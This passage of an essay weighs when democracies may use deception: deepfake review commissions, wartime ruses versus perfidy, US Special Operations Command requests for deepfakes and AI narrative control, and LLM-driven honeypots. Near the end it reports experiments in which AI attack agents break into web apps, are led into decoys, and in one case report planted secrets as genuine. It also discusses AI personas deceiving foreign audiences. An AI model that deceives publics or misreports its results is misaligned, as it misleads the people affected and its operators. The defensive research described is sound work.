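
In their example, the FBI finds a flaw in Microsoft Word. The NSA wants to use it against an Iranian drone factory, but the Pentagon runs Microsoft Office too, and if the Iranians discovered the attack, they could use the same flaw against the Americans. The board might therefore tell Microsoft about the flaw. If the target were the internal network of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and an attack seemed imminent, the board might let the NSA use it instead.

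Deepfakes raise a similar problem, because the agency that wants the operation would benefit while others would bear much of the harm. The comparison is imperfect, though, because agencies find software flaws but would have to make deepfakes. Microsoft is glad to hear about a bug, but a social media company that learns it has carried a government's forgery may stop cooperating. Retaliation is also easier with deepfakes, because anyone can now make a convincing one. The software board is itself an uncertain model, because outsiders know too little about how it reaches its decisions to say how much it restrains agencies.

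By 2024 the proposal had become a "deepfake equities commission". A senior director of the National Security Council would chair it, with members from the Departments of Defense, Justice, State and Treasury and from the office that coordinates US intelligence. An agency that wanted to use a deepfake would have to describe its content, its intended effect and the likely damage at home and among allies if it were exposed. The other members would challenge the request and ask whether an established method could do the same job. The president would approve each use, at least at first, though the defence secretary might take over during a war.

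The commission would also include someone from civil society with a security clearance, because security agencies tend to overlook effects at home. Suppose an agency wants a fake showing that a dictator is persecuting a minority. A voting-rights group might point out that members of that minority living in the United States would fear for their relatives and might lobby Congress on the basis of a lie. A health organisation might warn that if the fake leaked, fewer people would trust the government's advice on vaccines.

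Byman said on the podcast that choosing this person was among the hardest parts of the design. No department is responsible for the integrity of public information, and governments have a poor record of judging how far people trust them. Including one outsider partly meets Bok's demand that a would-be liar consult people with other loyalties. But the government would choose and vet that person, who could not discuss the proposal with anyone outside. Nobody on the commission would speak for the foreigners the fake might mislead, although the 2023 article suggested consulting pollsters who could estimate how those foreigners would react.

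Eugenia Lostri, the podcast's host, asked whether a committee could act in time to stop a massacre. Byman replied that committees speed up as they collect precedents, because members can compare each new proposal with one they have already approved. He cited the targeted killing of terrorist leaders, which at first received attention at the highest level and became "for better or worse, a more routinized bureaucratic procedure". This is a good answer about speed, but it is less reassuring about whether exceptions would stay rare. The authors foresee categories of deepfake that officials would approve in advance if use became more common.

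The procedure also fits some kinds of deception better than others, though Byman agreed with Lostri that it could cover any deliberate disinformation. A committee can watch a video before approving it, but an AI persona that talks to thousands of strangers writes something new in every reply. Members could approve the persona's instructions and the limits on what it says, but not each statement.

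### A line between war and peace

John Tramazzo, a US Army lawyer who teaches the law of war at the Naval War College, would settle most cases with a simpler rule. Writing in 2023 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he urged the American military to develop deepfakes for armed conflict but not to use them in competition short of it. He thought the damage to American credibility outweighs any benefit in peacetime.

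Tramazzo sorts deepfakes of real people by whether the person is alive and has consented. A deepfake of a living person without consent might show an Islamic State leader saying things that confuse his fighters or put off recruits. One made with consent might make an American commander appear to be in several places at once. A deepfake of a dead person who never consented might show Osama bin Laden criticising al-Qaeda's rank and file, though the law forbids degrading treatment of the dead. With consent given in advance, a wartime president could go on addressing the nation after being killed. The fifth category covers invented people and events, such as Vladimir Bondarenko, a Ukrainian blogger whom Russian hackers made up for a pro-Kremlin website. This category includes synthetic personas and is the only one for which Tramazzo suggests no military use.

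The two approaches lead to different results for the same proposals. Tramazzo's rule excludes the video of the disloyal general because the United States would not be at war with Russia, but the CSIS commission would at least consider it. The fake Islamic State video fits Tramazzo's wartime exception, but the commission would scrutinize it closely because recruits find such material on the open internet, where everyone else can see it too.

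Armed conflict changes the argument partly because armies expect their enemies to deceive them, and the law accepts this within limits. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses but forbids perfidy. A ruse misleads the enemy without breaking the law of war, and the article names "misinformation" as an example, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars*. Perfidy means persuading an enemy that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, and then betraying that trust in order to kill, injure or capture him. The United States does not accept that the ban covers capture.

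*"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2020), by Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crockett, gives examples of both unlawful and lawful deception. In a hypothetical unlawful case, a commander receives a fake video, made by the enemy, in which his own chief of defence staff announces that the enemy has agreed to surrender. He tells his troops to stand down, and the enemy soldiers walk into the city and attack. This is perfidy, because the defenders held their fire out of respect for the rule that protects people who surrender. If armies exploited that rule, soldiers would be afraid to accept a surrender. A fake message from a commander that sends his troops or supplies to the wrong place is a lawful ruse, because it doesn't undermine the law's protections.

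AI is already complicating the distinction. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) opens with a convoy that transmits humanitarian codes, so that an AI surveillance system classes it as medical and a weapons system holds its fire. The convoy then attacks. Article 37 refers to the confidence of an adversary, which raises the question of whether fooling a machine is enough for perfidy.

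A lawful ruse can still hurt civilians. In Jensen and Crockett's story, people hear about the surrender and come out of their shelters to celebrate, just before the attack. Commanders have a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and Jensen and Crockett think the false video may break it. *Liar's war* (2021) argues that wartime disinformation harms civilians too gravely for the law to keep treating it as an ordinary ruse. During the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, the Israeli military reportedly spread false word of a ground advance to lure Hamas fighters into tunnels, which it then attacked. Foreign news organisations reported the advance as fact, misleading readers around the world as well.

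### Leaks and grey zones

Both approaches depend on keeping a fake confined to a few viewers or a battlefield. A retired American officer told the CSIS authors that this was "really difficult", because nobody controls the material once it is out. Secret operations can leak even when they succeed. The Brookings paper cites a vaccination programme in Pakistan that the United States reportedly used as cover while trying to confirm where bin Laden was living. The deception had a narrow target, but it damaged trust in later, unrelated health campaigns.

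Defenders of exceptions can reply that officials should assume any deepfake will eventually be exposed. They would then approve one only if it was worth doing despite the exposure and they were willing to defend it publicly. This is close to Bok's publicity test, except that the public defense comes later. It would allow the evacuation ruse and rule out most other cases, which suits a policy of rare exceptions.

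Tramazzo's rule has a different weakness. It depends on knowing whether there is a war, so it gives little guidance for most rivalry between states, which takes place somewhere between war and peace. Nasu describes a "grey zone" in which an attacker might use false videos to pass off its special forces as local insurgents, so that nobody is sure an international conflict has begun. The wartime half of the rule is also broader than it looks, since Tramazzo's own examples involve al-Qaeda, al-Shabaab and the Islamic State, which the United States has fought for many years without a clear end point.

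Wartime deepfakes can also target the public. During its 2026 conflict with the United States, Iran spread AI-made images of a damaged American aircraft carrier, and one post claiming that a carrier had sunk drew eight million views, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). These fakes were aimed at political will in the democracies, not at soldiers. Tramazzo would confine American deepfakes to the tactical and operational levels of war, which excludes operations like this one. This limit on the audience protects the public more than a rule allowing deepfakes only in wartime would.

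Refusing to use deepfakes in the grey zone is a disadvantage, since adversaries will go on using them. Tramazzo accepts that disadvantage, and quotes General Laura Richardson, then in charge of US forces in Latin America, who promised that her command would tell the truth. US Special Operations Command seems less willing to accept it, since its wish list, reported by Biddle, included AI tools for influencing foreign audiences even when there is no war.

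### When a fake order starts a fight

Forged orders carry the greatest danger. The Brookings paper describes a hypothetical deepfake of a Russian general ordering his troops to withdraw from a besieged Ukrainian city so that aid can enter. The deepfake would save lives if the troops obeyed it. But if their commanders noticed the forgery, they would learn that someone had got into their communications, and they might take the intrusion for the start of an attack. They could strike first, or shut down the channels that would carry a genuine order to hold fire.

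No known war has begun with a deepfake, but several incidents show some of the steps by which one could. In January 2025, a member of Russia's parliament complained on the country's most-watched state channel that Donald Trump had threatened Putin. He had been fooled by a deepfake, as VOA's *Trump's 'make peace or die' message to Putin is deepfake* explains. In spring 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified what was on board. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) cites a source who said the mistake "almost started a war". Nobody had forged anything in that case, but a planted falsehood could have the same effect. In Gabon, a video in which the president appeared stiff and expressionless led critics to question his fitness to rule, and soldiers attempted a coup. Nobody established whether the video was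 fake.

In August 2026, Tucker reported a warning from Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, that simple AI tools were destroying leaders' confidence in digital information. Bradley worried that this would weaken the unity the United States needs to deter an attack or defend against one. Allies who cannot agree on what has happened will struggle to respond together, and an aggressor may count on that. Bradley's own staff had played AI pranks on him that he thought outsiders could not have detected. He was talking about adversaries' fakes, and his remedy was to expose hostile behaviour early and credibly. A democracy's own deepfakes would add to the doubt and undermine that remedy, because its exposures work only if people believe them.

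Supporters of exceptions have several answers. Subrahmanian says the review should include experts who have studied the adversary for decades, though the CSIS report concedes that reactions are hard to predict. Armies can also confirm orders with codes sent through a separate channel, which makes a forged order less dangerous but also less useful. Tramazzo's rule does better than the commission on this point because a false order cannot start a war between armies that are already fighting, though it might still widen it. The case of the disloyal general arises before the fighting starts, when a misjudgement does the most harm.

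Subrahmanian also argues that it may be wise to keep deepfakes available for cautious use unless every adversary agrees to give them up. The Brookings report had suggested seeking such an agreement, perhaps a United Nations code of conduct that drew on the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. It predicted little enthusiasm from states that already use deepfakes, but said even they might want limits on fakes that could disrupt industry or health care.

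## The case for using the same tools abroad

Rival governments are unlikely to give up deceptive AI, so some people want democracies to do more than keep such tools in reserve. Erol Yayboke argued for this in a 2025 CSIS commentary that takes the Roman emperor Augustus as its model. He writes that Augustus was effective because his messages resonated, but a pioneer because he timed and targeted them well. Yayboke thinks the debate over AI and propaganda focuses too much on defence and message content. He wants the United States to go on the offensive, with AI agents helping to decide who should receive a message and when.

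Some of the agents would find out who posts regularly in a country, on which platforms and about what, and how much influence each source has. They would pick the language models and search engines that suit the country, check one another's work and suggest sources for people to approve. Other agents would collect posts from the approved sources, sort and verify them, and give commanders a short summary that flagged any sudden shift. These agents could then suggest when and where to send a message, and write it.

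Almost all of this is reading, and an honest government could use it too. An embassy that wanted to publish a signed article in Hausa on the day a rumour broke would need the same map. Yayboke disagrees with Brandt in only one sentence, which says the United States "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets who show no restraint with their own agents. He does not explain what playing unfairly would involve, or whether the messages would carry the government's name. His later claim that America can win "without stooping to their level" seems closer to Brandt's view.

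He adds that the government should never use these tools at home, people should control the system at several points, and no message should encourage or excuse harm to civilians. He also suggests simulating thousands of outcomes before acting, though he offers no evidence that a simulation can predict how a foreign public will react. The rule about civilians protects them from violence but would still let an operator deceive them.

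The commentary discloses that Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, a company that uses AI to track public opinion in places that are hard to survey. The job gives him first-hand knowledge of the work and a reason to want governments to buy more of it, so his claims about how well agents perform need independent support.

### Louder messages or hidden senders

People who want governments to go on the offensive disagree about whether to use deception. Some want governments to argue faster and more aggressively in their own name, while others would hide the sender or invent facts. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's instructions to American diplomats in March 2026 left room for both approaches.

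On 30 March, while the United States was at war with Iran, Rubio signed a cable telling every US embassy and consulate to counter hostile messages, widen access to information, expose what adversaries were doing, promote local people who support American interests, and tell "America's story". *US directs embassies to team up against foreign ‘hostility’* (Gedeon, 2026), in the Guardian, reported that he also wanted "flag-forward branding" on American aid so that people would know who had paid for it. More than 700 American cultural centres and libraries abroad were to offer uncensored information, which, like the other measures, is open messaging.

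The instruction to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders is harder to classify. Gedeon describes the approach as designed to make American-funded narratives feel "locally organic rather than centrally directed". If that is accurate, it comes close to source deception. But the phrase is Gedeon's own, and neither Gedeon nor other journalists quote Rubio telling embassies to hide the funding. Later commentators repeated the description, so it is still only one piece of evidence. Whether the practice is deceptive would depend on disclosure. A teacher in Niger who makes a video and mentions that the embassy paid for it is messaging openly. If she leaves that out at the embassy's request, her viewers are deceived about the source, even if she believes every word.

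Rubio also told diplomats to coordinate with the Pentagon's psychological operations units. Satter (2026) reports in the Reuters article *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* that the cable gave no details of that cooperation. These units have traditionally tried to sway enemy soldiers. In 2015 they dropped tens of thousands of cartoon leaflets over Islamic State territory in Syria, showing recruits going into a meat grinder. They have also used fake accounts to spread doubts about a Chinese Covid-19 vaccine, over the objections of State Department officials.

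The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, welcomed the cable. In FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), Max Lesser and Kellie McSween point out that military psychological operations staff have worked with embassies for decades, for example against drug trafficking in Colombia in the 1990s. They cite Niger as an example of the harm neglect can do. Russian influence operations there began by 2020 and grew after the 2023 coup, when a civil society group created by the Russian foreign ministry handed out Russian flags at protests. Niger then ended its military agreement with Washington, and the United States lost a $280 million base. This is reasonable evidence that Russian messaging helped bring this about, but not of how much it helped, because the officers who had just taken power had their own reasons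 to change allies.

Lesser and McSween want the State Department to promote friendly influencers through its official channels, and they warn that messages people see as manipulative can backfire. They favor stronger overt messaging, and their support for the cable does not mean they endorse fake personas.

Kate Klonick, a law professor, objected on different grounds. Rubio had recommended X, Elon Musk's social media platform, and in particular its Community Notes, which let users attach corrections to posts. In *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*, Klonick (2026) argues that American platforms used to resist governments that wanted to use them for state messaging. Now the government was recommending by name a platform whose owner had recently worked for it. She also sees a reversal, because conservatives had argued at the Supreme Court that the Biden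 administration's contacts with platforms amounted to censorship, and the same political coalition was now directing diplomats to a favoured platform. She describes diplomats coordinating with X, whereas the news reports describe them only using it. Her concern about independence would apply even if every American message were true and signed.

The State Department had also made open messaging harder for itself. Uren (2026) notes in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* that Rubio had closed the department's counter-propaganda office the previous April. The administration had cut funding for Voice of America, Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia, whose distance from the government could make local audiences more willing to listen. Community Notes is a poor substitute because it checks individual claims rather than identifying campaigns, and a group that fakes disagreement among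 users can stop a note from appearing. A government that has weakened its own honest methods can hardly argue that it must deceive because those methods failed.

By October, Congress had asked the department to explain its plans. Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026) reported that the strategy had been reworked around influencers and decentralisation, and that lawmakers were wary of how the administration might use these resources as the midterm elections approached.

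### What the military asked for

US Special Operations Command has been much more explicit about deception. In October 2022 it added a section on propaganda to a public list of technology it wanted, asking for tools for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023) drew attention to the section the following March. Governments normally use the term "disinformation" only for what their enemies do. Rubio himself, as a senator in 2018, had called deepfakes the next wave of attacks on Western democracies.

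The full text of the procurement document appears in The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023). U.S. Special Operations Command wanted software to gather social media and local news so that its staff could direct messages better, and a "next generation" of deepfakes to send through unconventional channels. It also wanted to take over internet-connected devices and collect data from "local populaces" to learn which messages they would accept. The section mentions strong military rivals as the setting, but it does not limit these tools to wartime, and the devices the command wanted to enter belonged to ordinary residents.

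In its second wish list, from 2025, the command hoped to "suppress dissenting arguments" abroad. According to Biddle, its officials wrote that the information environment "moves too fast" for service members to engage an audience online, and they thought AI could let them "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". That is hard to reconcile with the human oversight its spokesperson promised. People could vet the agents' instructions, as a review committee might approve personas, but they could not vet every reply. Yayboke's human controls have the same problem once the agents start writing.

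These documents prove less than the headlines suggested. The 2023 text was an open call for short proposals from companies, universities and laboratories on capabilities that special forces would need within five to seven years. It proves that officials wanted the tools, had a use in mind and did not think the request too embarrassing to publish, but not that anyone offered a working product, that the command paid for one or that a commander used it. Tramazzo, writing for the Modern War Institute, found the interest "not entirely scandalous", because the command explores new technology for the rest of the military. Evidence of what the military has done has to come from operations that outsiders have exposed. In one, Pentagon contractors gave fake Twitter accounts AI-generated faces but did not use deepfake videos.

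Chris Meserole, who led work on AI at the Brookings Institution, told The Intercept that the Pentagon "should not be fighting fire with fire". He thought deepfakes cast doubt on all content, real or fake. He also said any military use would need review and oversight, so his position is close to that of Byman and his colleagues.

### Deceiving an enemy

Neither Yayboke nor the command explains why deceiving foreigners would be right. Philosophers have offered several arguments, and the oldest is self-defence. If a state may shoot soldiers who attack it, the argument goes, it may also lie to them, since lying seems milder.

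The philosopher James Edwin Mahon rejects this step. He argues that deception is worse than coercion, other things being equal, and that permission to coerce people never implies permission to deceive them. The first claim is open to doubt, since most soldiers would rather be tricked than killed. The second is more persuasive. A court may send a tax evader to prison, but that doesn't entitle the tax office to send him forged letters from his wife.

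Deceiving adversaries may be justified if they have forfeited their right not to be deceived. Cécile Fabre, an Oxford philosopher, defended espionage in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022) and restated and partly revised her argument in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law* (2024). She imagines a state called Green in conflict with Blue, an armed group that conquers territory partly through terrorism. Green's agent befriends Blue's fighters under a false identity and learns that they are planning an attack. Fabre argues that the fighters have forfeited their right not to be deceived because they threaten other people's fundamental rights, meaning rights to the freedoms and resources that people need for a flourishing life.

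On Fabre's account, fighters lose their protection against deception because of the threat they pose, whether or not they have lied to anyone. The hawkish argument, by contrast, often begins with the adversary's deceit. For Fabre, an army that attacks its neighbour may be deceived even if it has never lied, and a propagandist who spreads harmless nonsense has forfeited very little. The deception must also be necessary, proportionate and likely to work. Fabre excludes operations that serve an unjust war or merely pursue economic advantage.

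Fabre's harder case concerns bystanders. Green's agent moves into the household of a Blue commander, whose relatives have done nothing wrong. Her book allowed the agent to deceive them only as a side effect of deceiving the commander. The philosopher Lars Christie objected that a relative who discovered the truth might expose the agent, so the agent may deceive the family deliberately to prevent that. Fabre accepted the correction but still holds that deliberate deception is harder to justify than deception as a side effect.

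A 2026 operation in Iran fits her account well. According to a Politico report that Uren describes, the CIA planted a false story that a downed American airman had been found and was leaving the country by road. The aim was to distract Iranian forces while the US military got him out. Some civilians may have heard the story and believed it, but the plan would have worked just as well if none had.

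A fake Nigerien blogger is different, because he achieves nothing without deceiving Nigeriens. A supporter might borrow Christie's argument and say that people who believe Russian propaganda are a threat too, since they may help drive American troops out. But asking foreign soldiers to leave violates nobody's fundamental rights, and Niger was entitled to end the agreement. Losing the base hurt American interests, but it didn't take away any Nigerien's claim to honest treatment. FDD adds that Iran later bought 300 tons of concentrated uranium from Niger. Stopping a sale like that would be a more serious reason for deception, but the people to deceive would be the buyers and sellers.

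### Who has to pay for the adversary's lies

Yayboke's remark about fair play depends on what he means by "targets". The foreign targets who show no restraint are governments and their contractors, but his agents would map a whole online population, most of whom have never run a fake account. Similarly, if one lawyer in a trial forges a document, the other may expose the forgery and ask the judge to punish it, but may not forge a document in return, because that would deceive the jury.

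International law treats retaliation similarly. Under rules that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out in 2001, a wronged state may take countermeasures that would normally be unlawful. It may take them only against the state responsible, in proportion to the injury, and to make that state stop. The countermeasures need not be the same kind of act as the original wrong. A government that catches Russian officers running fake accounts can respond with the sanctions and cyber operations that Brandt proposes, which would hurt Moscow more directly than lying to readers in a third country.

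Supporters have a good answer to part of this. Freezing a colonel's bank account doesn't help a Nigerien who already believes the colonel's story, so someone has to reach that reader. A persona that posts only the truth would leave the reader better informed than the Russians did. Fabre considers similar reasoning in the case of the commander's household. She allows the agent to deceive the relatives for their own good if he can reasonably presume they would agree, but holds that he wrongs them if they would justifiably refuse.

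In Niger that presumption looks weak. The government wants to use a false name because it expects people to turn away if they see its real one, and that expectation is evidence that they would not agree. This weakens the argument for the persona in the cases where a persona would be most useful.

Supporters have a stronger case in countries where people want outside information and cannot safely get it. Yayboke points to censorship in China, Russia and Iran, and says that entering these information environments is as difficult as it is important. Suppose a regime is killing protesters, blocking every foreign site and arresting people who follow American accounts. A foreign government could run a channel that passes as a local one and lists which streets are safe. Many readers would probably approve if they knew who ran it. A defender of the strict position would first ask whether the government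 could smuggle in signed material or leave the channel anonymous, without inventing a local editor. If neither would work in time, it is hard to see how the channel would wrong anyone.

Fabre goes further. In *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* (2018), she argues that interfering in another country's election can be justified under certain conditions, and she includes disinformation about candidates among the methods. The justification is "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. A government that used disinformation this way would be deliberately deceiving voters, most of whom threaten nobody. Leveringhaus (2021), in *Beyond Military Humanitarian Intervention*, examines her proposal alongside an argument for assassinating tyrants, which suggests how extreme the circumstances would need to be. An argument for intervening in such circumstances gives little support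 to a permanent programme for controlling narratives.

### Duty to citizens and dirty hands

Another argument concerns the official's role. A private person may choose to lose an argument rather than lie, but a minister acts for millions of people. If she refuses to deceive and the country loses an ally, those people bear the consequences of her choice. This is a serious argument, and it explains why many decent officials are impatient with the strict position.

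A state's duty to protect its citizens does not by itself permit it to use every means of doing so. Fabre thinks a state owes the same duty of care to the other side's innocent civilians as to its own people. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, puts more weight on a state's own side. Yet Fabre reports that they agree on the conditions spies must meet, including distinguishing legitimate targets from everyone else. Even Omand's view therefore gives little support to a campaign aimed at a whole population.

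The minister might accept all this and still approve the campaign, admitting that it wrongs innocent people but arguing that the alternative is worse. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, gave this predicament its modern name, "dirty hands", after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In his best-known example, a political leader must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who may know where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a moral crime. A good politician would give the order, know that it was wrong and accept the guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* places this idea in a tradition going back to Machiavelli, which holds that a necessary evil is still an evil.

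This argument is more honest than saying there is no need to play fair, because anyone who makes it concedes that the people deceived have a complaint. It is also more demanding. Walzer's leader faces bombs that are about to go off, whereas the Special Operations Command wish lists describe equipment for everyday use over several years. Few influence operations would count as emergencies of that kind.

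Those who bear the guilt must also face some penalty. Walzer admired the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill an official and accept execution for it, and he worried that politicians rarely face any comparable penalty. A covert AI campaign makes this problem worse because a committee approves it in secret, agents write the messages, and nobody is held responsible if it stays secret.

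Critics have drawn the broader conclusion that dirty hands can never be democratic. *In Defence of Democratic Dirty Hands* replies to two of them, David Shugarman and Maureen Ramsay, starting with the charge that using undemocratic means is contradictory in principle. That charge seems too strong, because voters can knowingly allow a government to do certain wrongs in an emergency, provided they can judge the decision later.

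To make officials answerable later for covert deception, a supporter could propose requiring a named minister to sign each approval, record why honest methods would not work, and publish the record after a fixed number of years. Omand similarly wants proper authority on record so that courts and Parliament can hold officials to account. Such a rule would not make the deception fair to the people it misled, but it would give them and the voters someone to blame. It would also be a useful check beforehand, since a minister who is unwilling to sign probably has doubts about the operation.

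## The case for deceiving attackers but not audiences

A signed approval gives voters someone to blame when a government deceives the public. Another approach is to deceive only people who are in the middle of an attack, and never the public. On this view, a government may lie to a hacker inside its network, a fraudster on the telephone or a customer shopping for a cyberattack, but not to readers, even those who already believe an adversary's propaganda.

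Few people have written up this position as a doctrine, and it appears mainly in the practice of security agencies that run decoys and discuss them openly. Arguments made for the other positions support it. Fabre holds that people who threaten others' fundamental rights lose their claim to honest treatment, and someone who breaks into a hospital's computers does that by his own act. A decoy can also have the public rules, specific target and later review that make police deception easier to accept.

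### How a honeypot works

A decoy server has a believable name and responds to probes as a real server would. Because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, the first connection alerts the security team, which can cut the intruder off, or let him carry on and record which tools he uses and what he is looking for. A honeytoken is a smaller decoy, a fake password or access key left in a file, and anyone who tries to use it reveals that they have read the file.

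Honeypot designers have long had to choose between realism and safety. A simple decoy answers the first probe and little else, so a careful intruder soon notices. A fully working machine is more convincing, but the intruder may take it over and use it to attack others. *SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025), a review of the field, describes language models as a promised way to get both. When the intruder types a command, the honeypot passes it to a model, which has a description of the machine it should imitate and writes the text that machine would display. No command runs, so the intruder has no working machine to capture. The imitation can still fail, for example if the intruder creates a file and it is gone ten minutes later.

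*Honeyval* (2026) compared honeypots that run on language models with rule-based ones, using AI hacking agents as the attackers. The agents sent about 2.6 times as many requests to the language-model honeypots, which gave the defender more to study. Most of the agents failed to detect the deception, and on average the honeypot cost less to run than the attack. The rule-based honeypots were basic, however, so they were a fairly weak baseline.

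### Why a government can announce its decoys

Suppose an attacker chooses among targets that look alike. He gains G from breaking into a real one and loses L on a decoy. If a share p of the targets are decoys, his average return from an attempt is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only when p is below G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or one fifth. At that share, he averages four successes and one failure in every five attempts, so he gains 40, loses 40 and ends up with nothing. A ministry with 80 real servers would need 20 decoys to reach this threshold.

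The loss L can include more than wasted hours. An intruder who uses a secret software flaw on a decoy reveals it to the defender, who can then fix it everywhere. He may also leave evidence that leads to his arrest. If the loss is small, decoys deter little. A criminal whose software tries millions of addresses automatically may lose only 1 on each decoy, and with G still at 10, ten out of every eleven targets would have to be fake before he gave up. Even decoys that didn't deter him would still raise alarms.

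The formula also assumes that the attacker cannot tell which targets are fake. If he can spot and skip a share d of the decoys without loss, the threshold rises to G/(G + (1 − d)L). According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), AI attackers can recognise and avoid honeypots. In the example, the threshold would rise from one fifth to one third if the attacker spotted half the decoys, and to about 71 percent if he spotted nine in ten, so it depends heavily on how realistic the decoys are. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), a survey of more elaborate models, found that researchers had tested most of them only in simulation.

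This calculation holds even if the policy is public. A honeypot can catch people whether or not it is announced, but it can deter an attacker only if he knows, or at least suspects, that decoys exist. An intruder who has never heard of them acts as though p were zero.

A fake persona fails if its audience becomes too suspicious. Suppose a woman in Bangui is deciding whether to believe an unfamiliar account. She gains something if it belongs to an honest neighbour and loses something if a foreign ministry invented it. By the same calculation an intruder makes, she stops listening to strangers once she thinks enough accounts are fake. The ministry's persona then loses its audience, whereas a defender succeeds when intruders give up. This is the main reason a honeypot passes the publicity test and a fake local usually fails it.

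### Tests on professional hackers

The best evidence on whether announced decoys work comes from the Tularosa study, analysed in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021). Professional "red teamers", whom organisations hire to find weaknesses by attacking their systems, each spent a day trying to penetrate a copy of the same simulated network. The analysis covers 123 of them. The network had 50 real machines, and for about half the participants the researchers added 50 decoys. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attempt to break into them failed. The researchers also warned some participants in each half that there might be deception on the network.

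| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, false warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average detectable attempts on real machines with EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Average successful exploits that participants reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The warned participants who faced decoys generally made the least progress. They averaged about 19,700 decoy alerts, compared with 12,100 for the unwarned participants, and touched their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the vague warning sent people hunting for the deception. One warned participant, the only participant who correctly identified any decoys, also mistook several real machines for fakes and reported, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

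When participants faced decoys, 52 percent of their commands that contained a network address targeted a decoy. Half the machines were fake, so this is roughly what you would expect if they could not tell real from fake. Everyone in these groups also triggered a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine, a valuable warning for a defender who has time to respond.

A warning without any decoys had no statistically significant effect, although one participant on a clean network complained of spending most of the day on "rabbit holes that led me nowhere". Since there is little evidence that bluffing works, a government should announce decoys that it really has.

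The study has several weaknesses. The team ran many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space, which may make the pattern look tidier than it was. Thirteen participants without decoys and six with them took valuable files, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The participants were paid for one day's work and faced no risk of arrest. They would have kept attacking whatever the share of decoys, so the experiment tested whether decoys delay and expose attackers, not whether they deter them. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) drew the more modest conclusion that deception slows and confuses experienced attackers and sets off alarms.

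Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tried decoys outside the laboratory, in trials involving 121 organisations, 14 commercial suppliers and ten product tests, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. Most of the organisations thought decoys could be valuable, especially for detecting new threats. But they had few measures of results, a problem that Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists among the centre's main findings. The trials are therefore better evidence of what organisations think of decoys than of how many break-ins decoys prevent. The centre also warned that a badly configured decoy can create an opening for attackers or make its owners feel safer than they are.

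Only 10 percent of organisations announce that they use decoys. The NCSC thinks the rest may be missing an opportunity, since attackers who believe deception is in use seem less confident. The Tularosa Study supports announcing decoys, at least for organisations that have them.

### Tests on AI attackers

Attackers increasingly use AI agents, and newer experiments test whether software falls for decoys too. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested two AI attackers on 40 web applications with known critical flaws. The defence combined planted bait with a system that moved suspicious visitors to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of the real applications without the defence and five with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026, broke into 20 without the defence and none with it,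 although only 31 of its 40 runs against the defence were valid. On 20 new applications, ARTEX broke into 15 without the defence and none with it.

In many runs ARTEX still succeeded, but against the copy. It also reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of its 120 tasks against the defences, which would have misled a human operator who relied on its reports. Both attackers were told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but not whether there was a honeypot.

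Roh and colleagues did not test whether simply blocking the same suspicious visitors would have worked as well. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, made a similar comparison on a much smaller scale. He gave a small AI model 60 attempts to steal records from a mock service that leaked an access key. It succeeded in all 20 attempts while the leak was open and in none after he closed it. Adding a fake key after closing the leak prevented no further thefts, but it identified the attacker and cut it off in 19 of 20 sessions. The experiment tested only one weakness and a weak attacker, so it can't settle whether simpler defenses work as well as deception, but it does give a reason to fix known holes before adding decoys.

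Ghifiardi also ran a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key. It found the fake one, used that instead, and lost its access. Honeypots depend on honest users never touching the bait, which becomes less likely as people send AI agents to do their errands. Defenders should therefore treat a touched decoy as strong evidence of an attack, but not as proof. Roh and colleagues make a similar point about real users, since a visitor their system misjudged would have stayed on the fake copy.

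### Fake shops and a fake grandmother

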